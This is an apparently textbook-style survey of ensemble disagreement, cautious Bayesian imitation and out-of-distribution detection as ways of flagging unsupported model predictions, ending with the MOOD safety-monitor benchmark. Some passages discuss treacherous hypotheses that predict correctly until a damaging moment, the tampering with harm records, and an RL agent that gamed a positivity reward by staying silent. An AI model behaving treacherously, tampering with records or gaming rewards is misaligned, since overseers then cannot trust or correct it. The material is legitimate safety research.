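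## Disagreement between models trained from different seeds

A prediction is unconstrained if models that fit the training data equally well can differ on it. The most direct test is therefore to train several models on the same data and check whether their predictions differ. This doesn't require guessing in advance what unfamiliar prompts look like, or finding a direction in the network that signals an unknown name. The drawback is that every extra model needs its own training run.

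*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes the standard version of this test, the deep ensemble. Each member is the same network trained on the same data with a different seed, the number that starts the random number generator. The seed determines the starting weights and often the order of the training text, so each run ends with different weights but nearly the same loss.

### Telling disagreement from uncertainty

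Suppose two models consider only 1887 and 1923 as birth years for Ilse Varnholt, the invented botanist. One gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. Averaged, their predictions are 0.5 and 0.5, exactly what two good models would predict for a coin toss. The entropy of the average is 1 bit in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Subtracting the average entropy of the S separate predictions leaves the disagreement:

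$$D=H\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p_s\Big)-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}H(p_s)$$

This is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model. It measures how much one would learn about the outcome, on average, by finding out which model made the prediction.

| Case | Model A | Model B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented botanist (1887, 1923) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
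| Fair coin (heads, tails) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Shared mistake (wrong, right) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

Disagreement flags the invented botanist and not the coin, but it also doesn't flag the shared mistake. If the training text repeats the mistake, a disagreement score of zero correctly indicates training support. But two models can also make the same mistake for reasons other than the data, such as having the same architecture or being too small to learn the right pattern.

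### How much error an ensemble can reveal

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of language models' error shows up as disagreement. Some of a model's loss is unavoidable because text is partly random. If E is this floor, L̄ is the average loss of the separate models, and L_pool is the loss of their combined prediction, the avoidable loss splits in two:

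$$\bar L-E=\underbrace{(\bar L-L_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{visible as disagreement}}+\underbrace{(L_{\text{pool}}-E)}_{\text{shared by all members}}$$

Combining the predictions cancels errors on which the models differ and leaves the errors they share. Ravanbakhsh and Ngo's team average the log-probabilities and rescale them, so the part of the error that shows up as disagreement depends only on the predictions, not on which token comes next.

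Suppose one model gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and another gives it a 90% chance of tails. Each has an average loss of 1.74 bits, which is 0.74 bits above the minimum of 1 bit. Averaging their predictions gives 50–50 and a loss of 1 bit, so all 0.74 bits of avoidable loss show up as disagreement between the models. If both models gave heads a 90% chance, each would still have 0.74 bits of avoidable loss, but they would share the same error and comparing them would not reveal it.

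The team used web pages collected in August 2026 so that the models were less likely to have trained on them. Three of the public model families, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, include versions that differ only in their seeds. For Qwen, the team paired models of similar size from two generations, which also differ in training data and method. The team also trained its own small models, which predict text one byte at a time.

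In every family, larger models disagreed less. The disagreement fell roughly in proportion to the number of parameters raised to a small negative power, and the shared error fell faster:

| Family | Parameters per model | Exponent for disagreement | Exponent for shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 405 million | −0.200 | −0.285 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | −0.162 | −0.240 |
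| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | −0.152 | −0.256 |
| Qwen2.5 paired with Qwen3 | 0.5 billion to 15 billion | −0.118 | −0.276 |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | −0.200 | −0.326 |
| Byte-level models | 0.9 million to 170 million | −0.082 | −0.170 |

Based on the scaling exponents for the public families, models ten times larger disagree 24% to 37% less and have 42% to 53% less shared error. The exponents are not very precise. Including two smaller model sizes changes Pythia's disagreement exponent from −0.200 to −0.138.

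As models grow, the error that seeds share falls faster than the error that differs between them, so disagreement reveals a larger share of the avoidable loss. That share is still small, at about 5% for the smallest DataDecide models, 14% for the largest Delphi models and 15% for a pair of Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters. On ordinary web text, at least 85% of these models' avoidable loss was therefore error that other seeds would repeat. Much of this shared error comes from models being too small, on prompts where the training data may well determine the answer, so the 85% is not the fraction of unconstrained predictions that an ensemble misses.

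### The unknown floor

These percentages depend on E, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it by extrapolating the loss curves and got 0.317 nats per byte of text (a nat is about 1.44 bits), with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss that any model they tested had achieved on the same pages. The choice makes a large difference for the Delphi models:

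| Assumed floor, nats per byte | Visible share, 447 million parameters | Visible share, 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

A floor of zero would implausibly mean that text is perfectly predictable. But the table shows that the visible share grows partly because of the assumed floor. For the public families, the trend reverses if the floor is below a threshold, which is between 0.14 and 0.20 depending on the family. The measured disagreement and its decline with size don't depend on the floor.

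### Which texts models disagree about

Disagreement was higher on four kinds of specialized text than on ordinary web text, in some cases several times as high. The four were chess game records, molecules written as strings of letters and symbols, folk tunes in a text notation, and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Larger models still disagreed less than smaller ones.

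This result is encouraging for a detector, but the researchers did not establish that the training data lacked these texts. They also measured disagreement per byte. Tokenizers probably split chemical formulas into shorter tokens than English prose, which would raise disagreement per byte even if the models disagreed equally about each token.

Disagreement fell sharply over roughly the first 16 tokens of a passage and then changed little, even when the Qwen models received more than 32,000 tokens. It also fell with model size, but more slowly on tokens that are hard to predict, so these tokens account for a larger share of the disagreement in larger models.

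To test disagreement at individual positions in a text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treated a stronger model's prediction as the truth. They measured how far the ensemble's members were from it and tried to predict that distance from the disagreement, or from the entropy of a single member. These are the shares of the variance explained for the largest models in each test:

| Family | Disagreement | Entropy of one model |
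|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| DataDecide | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Delphi | 0.35 | 0.12 |

A probe like the one Ahdritz and colleagues trained did worse than either entropy or disagreement, though it had only 1,152 training examples. For the byte-level models, entropy did better than disagreement at every size.

The comparison favours disagreement because the stronger model was a larger Qwen for Qwen and a larger Delphi for Delphi. The test therefore doesn't count any mistake the whole family makes, and disagreement can't reveal those mistakes.

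### What cheaper ensembles lose

Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so an obvious shortcut is to train one model part of the way, copy it, and continue each copy with the remaining data in a different order. This is called late branching. Another is to freeze a finished or nearly finished model and train several low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights that modify its layers. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested both with their byte-level models:

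| Share of training in common | What differs afterwards | Disagreement kept, compared with separate training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | all weights | 90% to 104% |
| 2.5% | all weights | 83% to 97% |
| 12.5% | all weights | 66% to 72% |
| 62.5% | all weights | 25% to 38% |
| 62.5% | low-rank adapters only | 9% to 18% |

They fitted a curve to the results for late branching. If f is the share of training in common, then

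$$\text{share of disagreement lost}\approx 0.857\,f^{\,0.445}$$

The formula gives a loss of 63% at f = 0.5, yet sharing half the training of two models saves only a quarter of the total computation. The formula must be wrong at f = 1, where it gives 86% even though the models are identical and the loss must be 100%. The team also trained the adapters with a different optimizer, so their low rank may not be the only reason they disagreed so little.

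All of these models had at most 170 million parameters, and the researchers tested one parent model per size. If the pattern holds for larger models, it is a problem for anyone who has a single pretrained model and can train only adapters. If that model already tends to give 1887 as Ilse Varnholt's birth year, adapters trained on other subjects will probably all give the same year.

Rewarding models for disagreeing doesn't solve the problem. When the team added such a reward during late branching, disagreement rose to 2.3 to 2.7 times its previous level. But the models also became worse at predicting text, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the added benefit from combining models that disagreed more. Reizinger and colleagues had made models differ on strings outside the training support without increasing their loss. Here, the reward applied to the training text, where the data constrain the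 predictions.

### Whether one larger model would do as well

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that a single larger network offers the same benefits as an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four medium-sized image classifiers with one larger classifier that performed equally well overall. The ensemble and the larger classifier helped on mostly the same pictures. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on familiar pictures and 0.76 on pictures from a newly collected test set.

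One study found that ensembles disagreed more on pictures from a different source than on familiar ones. But when the separate models were equally uncertain about familiar and unfamiliar pictures, they disagreed by nearly the same amount on both. A detector that already used the models' average uncertainty would therefore gain little from adding their disagreement.

This is strong evidence against using disagreement to detect a change of distribution, at least of the kind tested. But the unfamiliar pictures showed the same categories of object as the training pictures, sometimes blurred or taken from another collection, so the training data may well have determined most of the labels. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the training data don't determine the answer, as with a question about a botanist who doesn't exist.

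Abe and colleagues give a reason to doubt that ensembles handle unfamiliar inputs properly. In their demonstration, exact Bayesian inference, which weights every model under consideration by how well it explains the data, did produce more disagreement on these inputs, even after allowing for noise. They conclude that a few networks trained from different seeds are a biased sample of the plausible models.

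Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mostly confirm that, at present sizes, a single larger model is more accurate than an ensemble. Most of the ensembles they tested had a higher loss on ordinary text than single models of the same total size or training compute, although some did better on specialized text. Their formulas predict that pairs will eventually overtake single models, but uncertainty about E makes the prediction very vague. For Pythia, the crossover would come somewhere between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per model.

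A larger model can't replace an ensemble for detecting predictions that the training data doesn't constrain. If the model gives the year 1887 a probability of 90%, that probability doesn't show whether a model from a second training run would have answered 1923.

### Whether disagreement disappears in large models

Kirsch raises a more basic problem, which is that two large ensembles can agree almost perfectly even when their members do not. Suppose half of all training runs give 1887 a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The average of 100 such models will usually be within a few percentage points of 0.5, and so will the average of another 100. As the number of models in each ensemble grows, the difference between the two averages goes to zero.

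Kirsch suggests that a wide neural network may do something similar internally, because its layers add up the contributions of many units. If so, separately trained large networks would all make broad predictions for the invented birth year, and disagreement between them could no longer distinguish it from a coin toss.

The experiments partly support this. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of up to 12. Larger groups disagreed less with each other about pictures of house numbers, and their disagreement was slightly worse at detecting those pictures. Wider networks trained on handwritten digits also disagreed less with each other, at about the same accuracy, but their disagreement was slightly better at telling clothing from digits. This is possible because a detector only needs disagreement to be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, which can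 hold even if disagreement falls on both.

Kirsch also recovered much of the lost disagreement from a single wide network by switching off different parts of it to make ten smaller networks. This is consistent with Kirsch's hypothesis of a hidden ensemble, but the procedure chose parts that differed as much as possible, so it may have created some of the disagreement.

For language models, the results of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that disagreement declines slowly with model size rather than collapsing. With the exponents from the public families, making a model a thousand times larger would still leave 25% to 44% of the disagreement. This extrapolates from models of at most 15 billion parameters, and most of the true seed ensembles were much smaller. They also point out that Kirsch did not consider how fast the shared error falls. If it falls faster than disagreement does, disagreement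 can shrink and still account for a larger part of the models' error.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Outsiders who can't train a second model can compare models from different companies. These differ more than models trained from different seeds, but they still share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even those from different companies.

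Models can be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since accurate models would agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. Neither explanation makes agreement a more useful sign of correctness on such questions.

More recent work also suggests that different models share mistakes. In an exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, at least for the two smaller Claude models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This figure exaggerates how much the models share mistakes, because the outcomes are uncertain.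 If several forecasters correctly give every fair coin toss a probability of 50%, their errors are identical although none has made a mistake. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which suggests that the models are unusually alike, but the figures for people come from other research.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them were wrong together on only 1.6%. They disagreed on every other question that any of them got wrong, so a detector that flagged any disagreement would have caught nearly all the errors. It would also have flagged many questions that the best model answered correctly.

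### Using disagreement between companies' models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned such comparisons into a score that needs only the models' written answers. It compares how similar a model's answers are to each other with how similar they are to other models' answers:

$$U=\mathbb{E}[\text{sim}(r,r')]-\mathbb{E}[\text{sim}(r,q)]$$

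Here r and r' are two answers from the model under test, and q is an answer from another model. In these examples, similarity is 1 if two answers are the same and 0 if they differ. If one model always gives 1887 as Ilse Varnholt's birth year and the other always gives 1923, the score is 1 − 0 = 1. If both always give 1809 for Charles Darwin, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If both simulate a fair coin flip, two answers match half the time whether or not they come from the same model, so the score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

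Disagreement between models exposes the confidently invented birth year that semantic entropy missed. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most self-consistent, the wrong ones had clearly higher disagreement scores than the right ones. Combining the disagreement score with a measure of self-consistency detected wrong answers better than self-consistency alone, even with the same total number of samples. It helped most on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions.

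Disagreement between different companies' models is weaker evidence about any one model's training support than disagreement between models trained on the same data from different seeds. One company's data may include an obscure person's birth year while another's do not. The models would then disagree about the year even though the question is within the first model's training support.

Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models the same multiple-choice questions four times, moving the options to different letters each time. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81% of the time with the options in their original order. Apart from differences in overall accuracy, the main pattern in the models' errors followed the letter of the correct answer rather than the content of the question,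 so it did not reflect missing knowledge. Comparing models still worked well in one case, where agreement with two larger models flagged Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than 100 of its own samples did.

### When all the models agree

Agreement among a few models can be luck. Suppose 20% of training runs would produce a model that gives a different answer from the rest. With five runs, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the models gives that answer, and it would take 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

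Training with more seeds doesn't help if it almost never produces the models that fit the data but predict differently. For instance, the five Glow image models all assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to photographs, even though the training loss barely constrains that ranking. Whether such a prediction counts as settled depends on whether "the kind of model" includes the biases of the training method.

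Agreement can still be informative. If five separately trained models all answer 85,122 to an addition problem that none of them has seen, coincidence is implausible because there are so many possible wrong answers. Something the models share must have produced the answer. It could be the rule for addition, learned from examples, but in other cases it could be a common error in the data or a bias of the architecture. Finding out which requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as the training text or an independent check of the answer.

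## Imitators that ask for help when plausible models disagree

If the candidate models form a known list, a program can compare all the plausible ones, not just the few that someone has trained, and decline to answer when they disagree. Researchers have proved how often such a program will decline and how wrong its answers can be, but the proofs rely on assumptions that language models do not meet.

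### Knowing what it knows

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) set rules for a learner that may decline to answer. The learner receives one input at a time, and an adversary may choose the inputs. For each input, the learner must output either a prediction within ε of the truth or "I don't know". If it outputs "I don't know", it then sees the correct answer. One inaccurate prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" outputs must also stay below a limit fixed in advance.

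With a finite list of hypotheses and no noise, the learner can keep every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If they all make the same prediction, it outputs that prediction. If they differ, it outputs "I don't know", and the correct answer then rules out at least one of them. With N hypotheses, the learner outputs "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

Their example is a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he or she is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With three patrons, there are six hypotheses about who has which role. Suppose Ann starts the fights and Cal is the peacemaker:

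| Who is in the bar | Hypotheses left | Their predictions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben and Cal | 6 | all "no fight" | "no fight" |
| Ann and Ben | 6 | 2 "fight", 4 "no fight" | "I don't know" (a fight follows) |
| Ann and Cal | 2 | both "no fight" | "no fight" |
| Ann | 2 | 1 "fight", 1 "no fight" | "I don't know" (a fight follows) |
| Ben | 1 | "no fight" | "no fight" |

The learner is right about Ann and Cal, although it has never seen them together, because the data and the list of hypotheses determine the prediction. With ten patrons, a learner that memorized each group separately might need to output "I don't know" 1,024 times, while this one needs to do so at most 89 times.

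The list can even be infinite. In another example, the cost of a step on a map is a weighted sum of three features, with unknown weights. If a step with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1, then (0, 1, 1) must cost 2. The cost of (0, 0, 1) could still be anything, and Li and colleagues call it "unconstrained". Ordinary regression might choose weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit both observations exactly, and predict a cost of 1 for that step, although its true cost in the example is 0.

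Noise slows learning but does not prevent it. To estimate a coin's probability of heads to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, the learner needs about ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses, or 738 for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. After that, it can output "50%" for a fair coin without declining again, even though each toss remains unpredictable.

A learner that never guesses can have to say "I don't know" very often, though. Suppose a lamp lights only if certain switches among 40 are all on, and the learner doesn't know which. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "off" whenever it is unsure, and will be wrong at most 41 times. A learner that must never be wrong could need to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times.

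### Taking the lowest plausible probability

A single observation rarely rules out a hypothesis about text, because almost any next word is possible. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) therefore weighs hypotheses instead of eliminating them. Its program imitates a demonstrator, such as a person doing a job, and can hand any decision back to the demonstrator. Each hypothesis gives the probabilities of the demonstrator's next action. It starts with a prior weight, which Bayes' rule raises or lowers according to how well the hypothesis predicted past actions.

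The imitator ranks the hypotheses by their current, or posterior, weight. It keeps the n-th hypothesis if

$$w_n\ge\alpha\,(w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n)$$

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and α = 0.1, it keeps the first two. The third has only 8% of the combined weight of the top three. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses.

The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it. Since these minimums can add up to less than one, it uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator. Here are three cases with two kept hypotheses:

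| Case | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Lowest probabilities | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible actions | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Invented botanist (1887, 1923) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Fair coin (heads, tails) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

If the true hypothesis is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator is to take it. So the imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

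Asking can still shift the overall probabilities. Suppose the second hypothesis in the top row is correct. The imitator takes the first action itself 60% of the time and asks 30% of the time. The demonstrator takes that action in 60% of the cases where the imitator asks, which brings the total to 78%. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ, an action's overall probability can rise by a factor of up to 1 + θ. These factors can compound over many steps, so a guarantee about bad events also requires a limit on how often the imitator asks.

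### What the theorems promise

Cohen and colleagues prove such a limit. If θ_t is the chance of asking at step t, |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\Big]\le\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

The limit applies to the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, so the imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often. For example, the chance of asking at step t could be one over the square root of t, which is one in 100 at step 10,000 and one in 1,000 at step one million.

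A second theorem states that the true hypothesis is kept for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 0.01, then α = 0.001 guarantees at least 90% and α = 0.0001 at least 99%. But making α ten times smaller makes the limit on asking for help a thousand times larger.

A third theorem shows that if an unwanted event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge, it stays unlikely with the imitator. This holds as long as the imitator has not discarded the true hypothesis and an action has the same effect whoever chooses it.

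The guarantees are extremely loose. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the limit on the sum of cubes is about five trillion. Over 1,000 steps with the same values, the third theorem gives a bound below 100% only for events less likely than one in 10^500,000. The bound does go to zero as the event becomes less likely.

The imitator did far better than its guarantees in a small simulation. The demonstrator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly did not match their tastes, about which there were 531,441 hypotheses. Each run had 32,768 steps, and about three-eighths of them called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. With equal prior weights, the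 theorem's limit for this case is about 10^50. However, the true hypothesis was among those the imitator considered, and the program could calculate every weight exactly.

### Why averaging the hypotheses is not enough

A more common Bayesian method averages the hypotheses' predictions instead of taking the minimum. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this is risky in new situations. For any hypothesis that fits the data, they construct another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and completely different ones afterwards. Both predict the existing data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays where the prior set it.

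Suppose the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in the program that computes it. If the change of behaviour takes 20 more bits to describe, the altered hypotheses keep about a millionth of the weight. Averaging over the hypotheses would rarely produce the strange behaviour, but reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most reward. Developers usually limit the model's KL divergence from its original predictions, but adopting a behaviour that originally had a one-in-a-million chance adds only about 20 bits, however long the behaviour then lasts.

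The team tested a related effect with Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 20 nats over the whole conversation. It learned to write nothing, because the student then wrote nothing either and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Agents limited to 10 nats also moved towards writing nothing.

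Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000 under the original model, Mixtral. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent like this, so Mixtral probably overestimates how likely this silence is. This supports their explanation but does not test the theorem directly, because Mixtral does not explicitly average over hypotheses.

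Taking the lowest probability would solve the problem in theory. If the true hypothesis is among those kept, any behaviour close to the cautious imitator's predictions is at least as close to the demonstrator's behaviour.

### Which assumptions a trained transformer breaks

The true hypothesis must be among those the imitator considers. A transformer of fixed size almost certainly fails this condition, because no setting of its weights exactly reproduces the process that generates human text. If all the hypotheses make the same error, for instance because the models are too small, the imitator would not ask for help. Cohen and colleagues accept that some mismatch is unavoidable. They hope that a close approximation would be enough, but have not proved it.

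The true hypothesis also needs a reasonable prior weight, which the designer must estimate to choose α. In the discussion of Michael Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether the true hypothesis would have enough weight. He worried about treacherous hypotheses, which predict the demonstrator correctly until a moment when an error would do great damage. If hypotheses take a trillion bits to describe, the intended one could easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one. The treacherous one would then start with about 10^30 times the weight, and asking the demonstrator a number of questions proportional to that ratio would be unworkable.

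Cohen expected the intended hypothesis to be simpler, since a treacherous one must compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to deviate. Christiano replied that part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it. Neither argument shows how large the ratio would be for a real network.

The second assumption, that a program can compute the posterior weights, clearly fails for an ordinary transformer. Training produces one set of network weights and discards information about the alternatives. Christiano compared training to searching for the single most probable hypothesis. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no leading language model was trained on the cautious principle, and that it was an open question how to approximate it. They considered an ensemble a possible first step, but where errors could be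 catastrophic, they would not endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant kinds of hypothesis.

Asking a model for probabilities is no substitute for comparing several plausible models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes tests of whether language models update their beliefs about competing hypotheses as Bayes' rule requires. A model could pass these tests without having any record of the other networks that would have fitted its training data.

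Finally, this approach needs a demonstrator who can answer the model's questions. A language model in ordinary use usually has no demonstrator and does not learn from each answer. A company could provide a demonstrator and update the model after each answer, but frequent questions would make the system impractical. If the model had a 1% chance of asking for help before each token, it would complete fewer than 1% of 500-token replies without asking. Even an available demonstrator would not know the answer to a prompt about events ten years from now.

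### Agreement without posterior weights

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid posterior weights by using a fixed group of k models, at least s of which the user hopes are safe. Their program picks a model at random, draws a response y from it, and accepts the response with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities for } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities for } y}$$

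If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it abstains. For example, suppose two models assign probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) to two possible answers. With s = 1 and R = 1, it outputs the answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1 and abstains with probability 0.3, which are the same probabilities as the cautious imitator's.

The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", even if nobody knows which models are safe. With three attempts instead of one, the program in the example abstains only 2.7% of the time, but the limit on risk triples.

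The guarantee does not help if all the models give unsafe answers to a prompt. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may have few probable responses in common. The program may therefore abstain because the models word the same answer differently, so a high abstention rate is weak evidence that the training data do not determine the answer.

### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

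In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use the same idea to block dangerous actions. They compare it to a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. A majority vote can go wrong if the correct member is in the minority. Following the member who predicts the most harm avoids underestimating the danger, but the committee should ignore members whose theories are implausible.

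Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an action's chance of harm under them is 1%, 2% and 50%, respectively. The weighted average is 6.2%, so a system that blocks anything above 10% would allow the action. With α = 0.05, the cautious rule keeps all three theories and blocks the action. With α = 0.2, it drops the third theory and allows the action. The team proves that if α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the kept theories is at least the true risk at every step.

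They tested this in a game with ten possible actions and 1,024 theories about the rewards. Any reward above a certain level set off an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the weighted average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The cautious rule therefore had no clear advantage over the weighted average, even in a game small enough that every theory's weight could be calculated.

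Data may also not distinguish between two theories of what counts as harm. One might predict when harm occurs and the other when someone records it, and both fit equally well as long as the records are accurate. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small enough α will probably keep both theories, so the system could avoid tampering with the records if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

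They list overcaution, the amount of computation needed for the weights and errors in the estimates as open problems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a later design, which trains a neural network to estimate the posterior probability that a statement is true. A separate layer then releases the answer, withholds it or checks it against a guardrail. The paper's arguments for accuracy and safety still depend on the network approximating the posterior well.

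### When detecting unfamiliar inputs is learnable

Recognizing inputs from a different distribution also requires strong assumptions, even though the detector does not need to predict what follows them. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a method that trains only on familiar data can get close to the best possible detector of its kind, given enough examples. They extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

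No method can do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. One obstacle is that the two distributions can overlap. If colleagues and spammers can both send the same message, whether to flag it depends on how often spammers send it, which can't be learned from a collection of ordinary mail. This obstacle is separate from the earlier result that every detector does no better than chance on some outliers.

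Fang and colleagues prove that, even when overlap is ruled out, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length meet this condition, but that helps little if any prompt missing from the training data might be unfamiliar. The only safe detector then flags every prompt it has not seen, including nearly all ordinary long ones.

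Learning to detect unfamiliar data is more feasible when only a limited number of familiar distributions are possible. It then works exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single detector can be nearly the best available on both the familiar data and every kind of unfamiliar data that might appear. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found less demanding conditions by separating two questions. One is whether a detector can eventually learn, even if the number of examples it needs depends on the data. The other is whether some number of examples, known in advance, is always enough. These are their answers when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide:

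| What else is known in advance | Can it eventually learn? | Is there a number that is always enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no |
| A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | yes | yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited, known size |
| A limit on how abruptly the density of either kind of input changes | yes | yes, under the same condition |
| The familiar region has no dents or holes | no | no |
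| The familiar region has no dents or holes, and its inputs have a probability density | yes | no |

The last two rows apply to inputs with at least two dimensions. The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and a detector that guards against all of them has to flag too many familiar inputs.

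If the minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is known, the detector can accept everything within that distance of a training example. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that many detectors succeed on benchmarks because the test data have convenient properties such as this gap. But the detector can need an enormous number of examples to cover all the familiar inputs. In 100 dimensions, if those inputs fill a ball with twice the radius of the accepted region around each example, covering it takes at least 2^100, or about 10^30, examples.

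The detector in the last row accepts points inside the convex hull of the training examples. Balestriero and colleagues found that in high dimensions this hull almost never contains new points.

No known minimum distance separates a language model's embeddings of familiar prompts from its embeddings of unfamiliar ones. A sentence about the invented botanist Ilse Varnholt can differ from one about a real botanist only in the name, so a radius large enough to include new sentences about real botanists may also include the one about Varnholt.

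## Detectors in a safety monitor: the MOOD benchmark

A detector that misses some kinds of unfamiliar input may still be useful if it catches problems that other safeguards miss. Companies often use a second model, a safety classifier, to read an AI assistant's conversations and flag harmful ones. The classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can miss kinds of misbehaviour that its developers did not anticipate. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether perplexity, Mahalanobis distance or an ensemble can help catch such misbehaviour. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

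### A training set with deliberate gaps

Existing safety classifiers were trained on so much data that it is hard to find misbehaviour new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of misbehaviour for testing.

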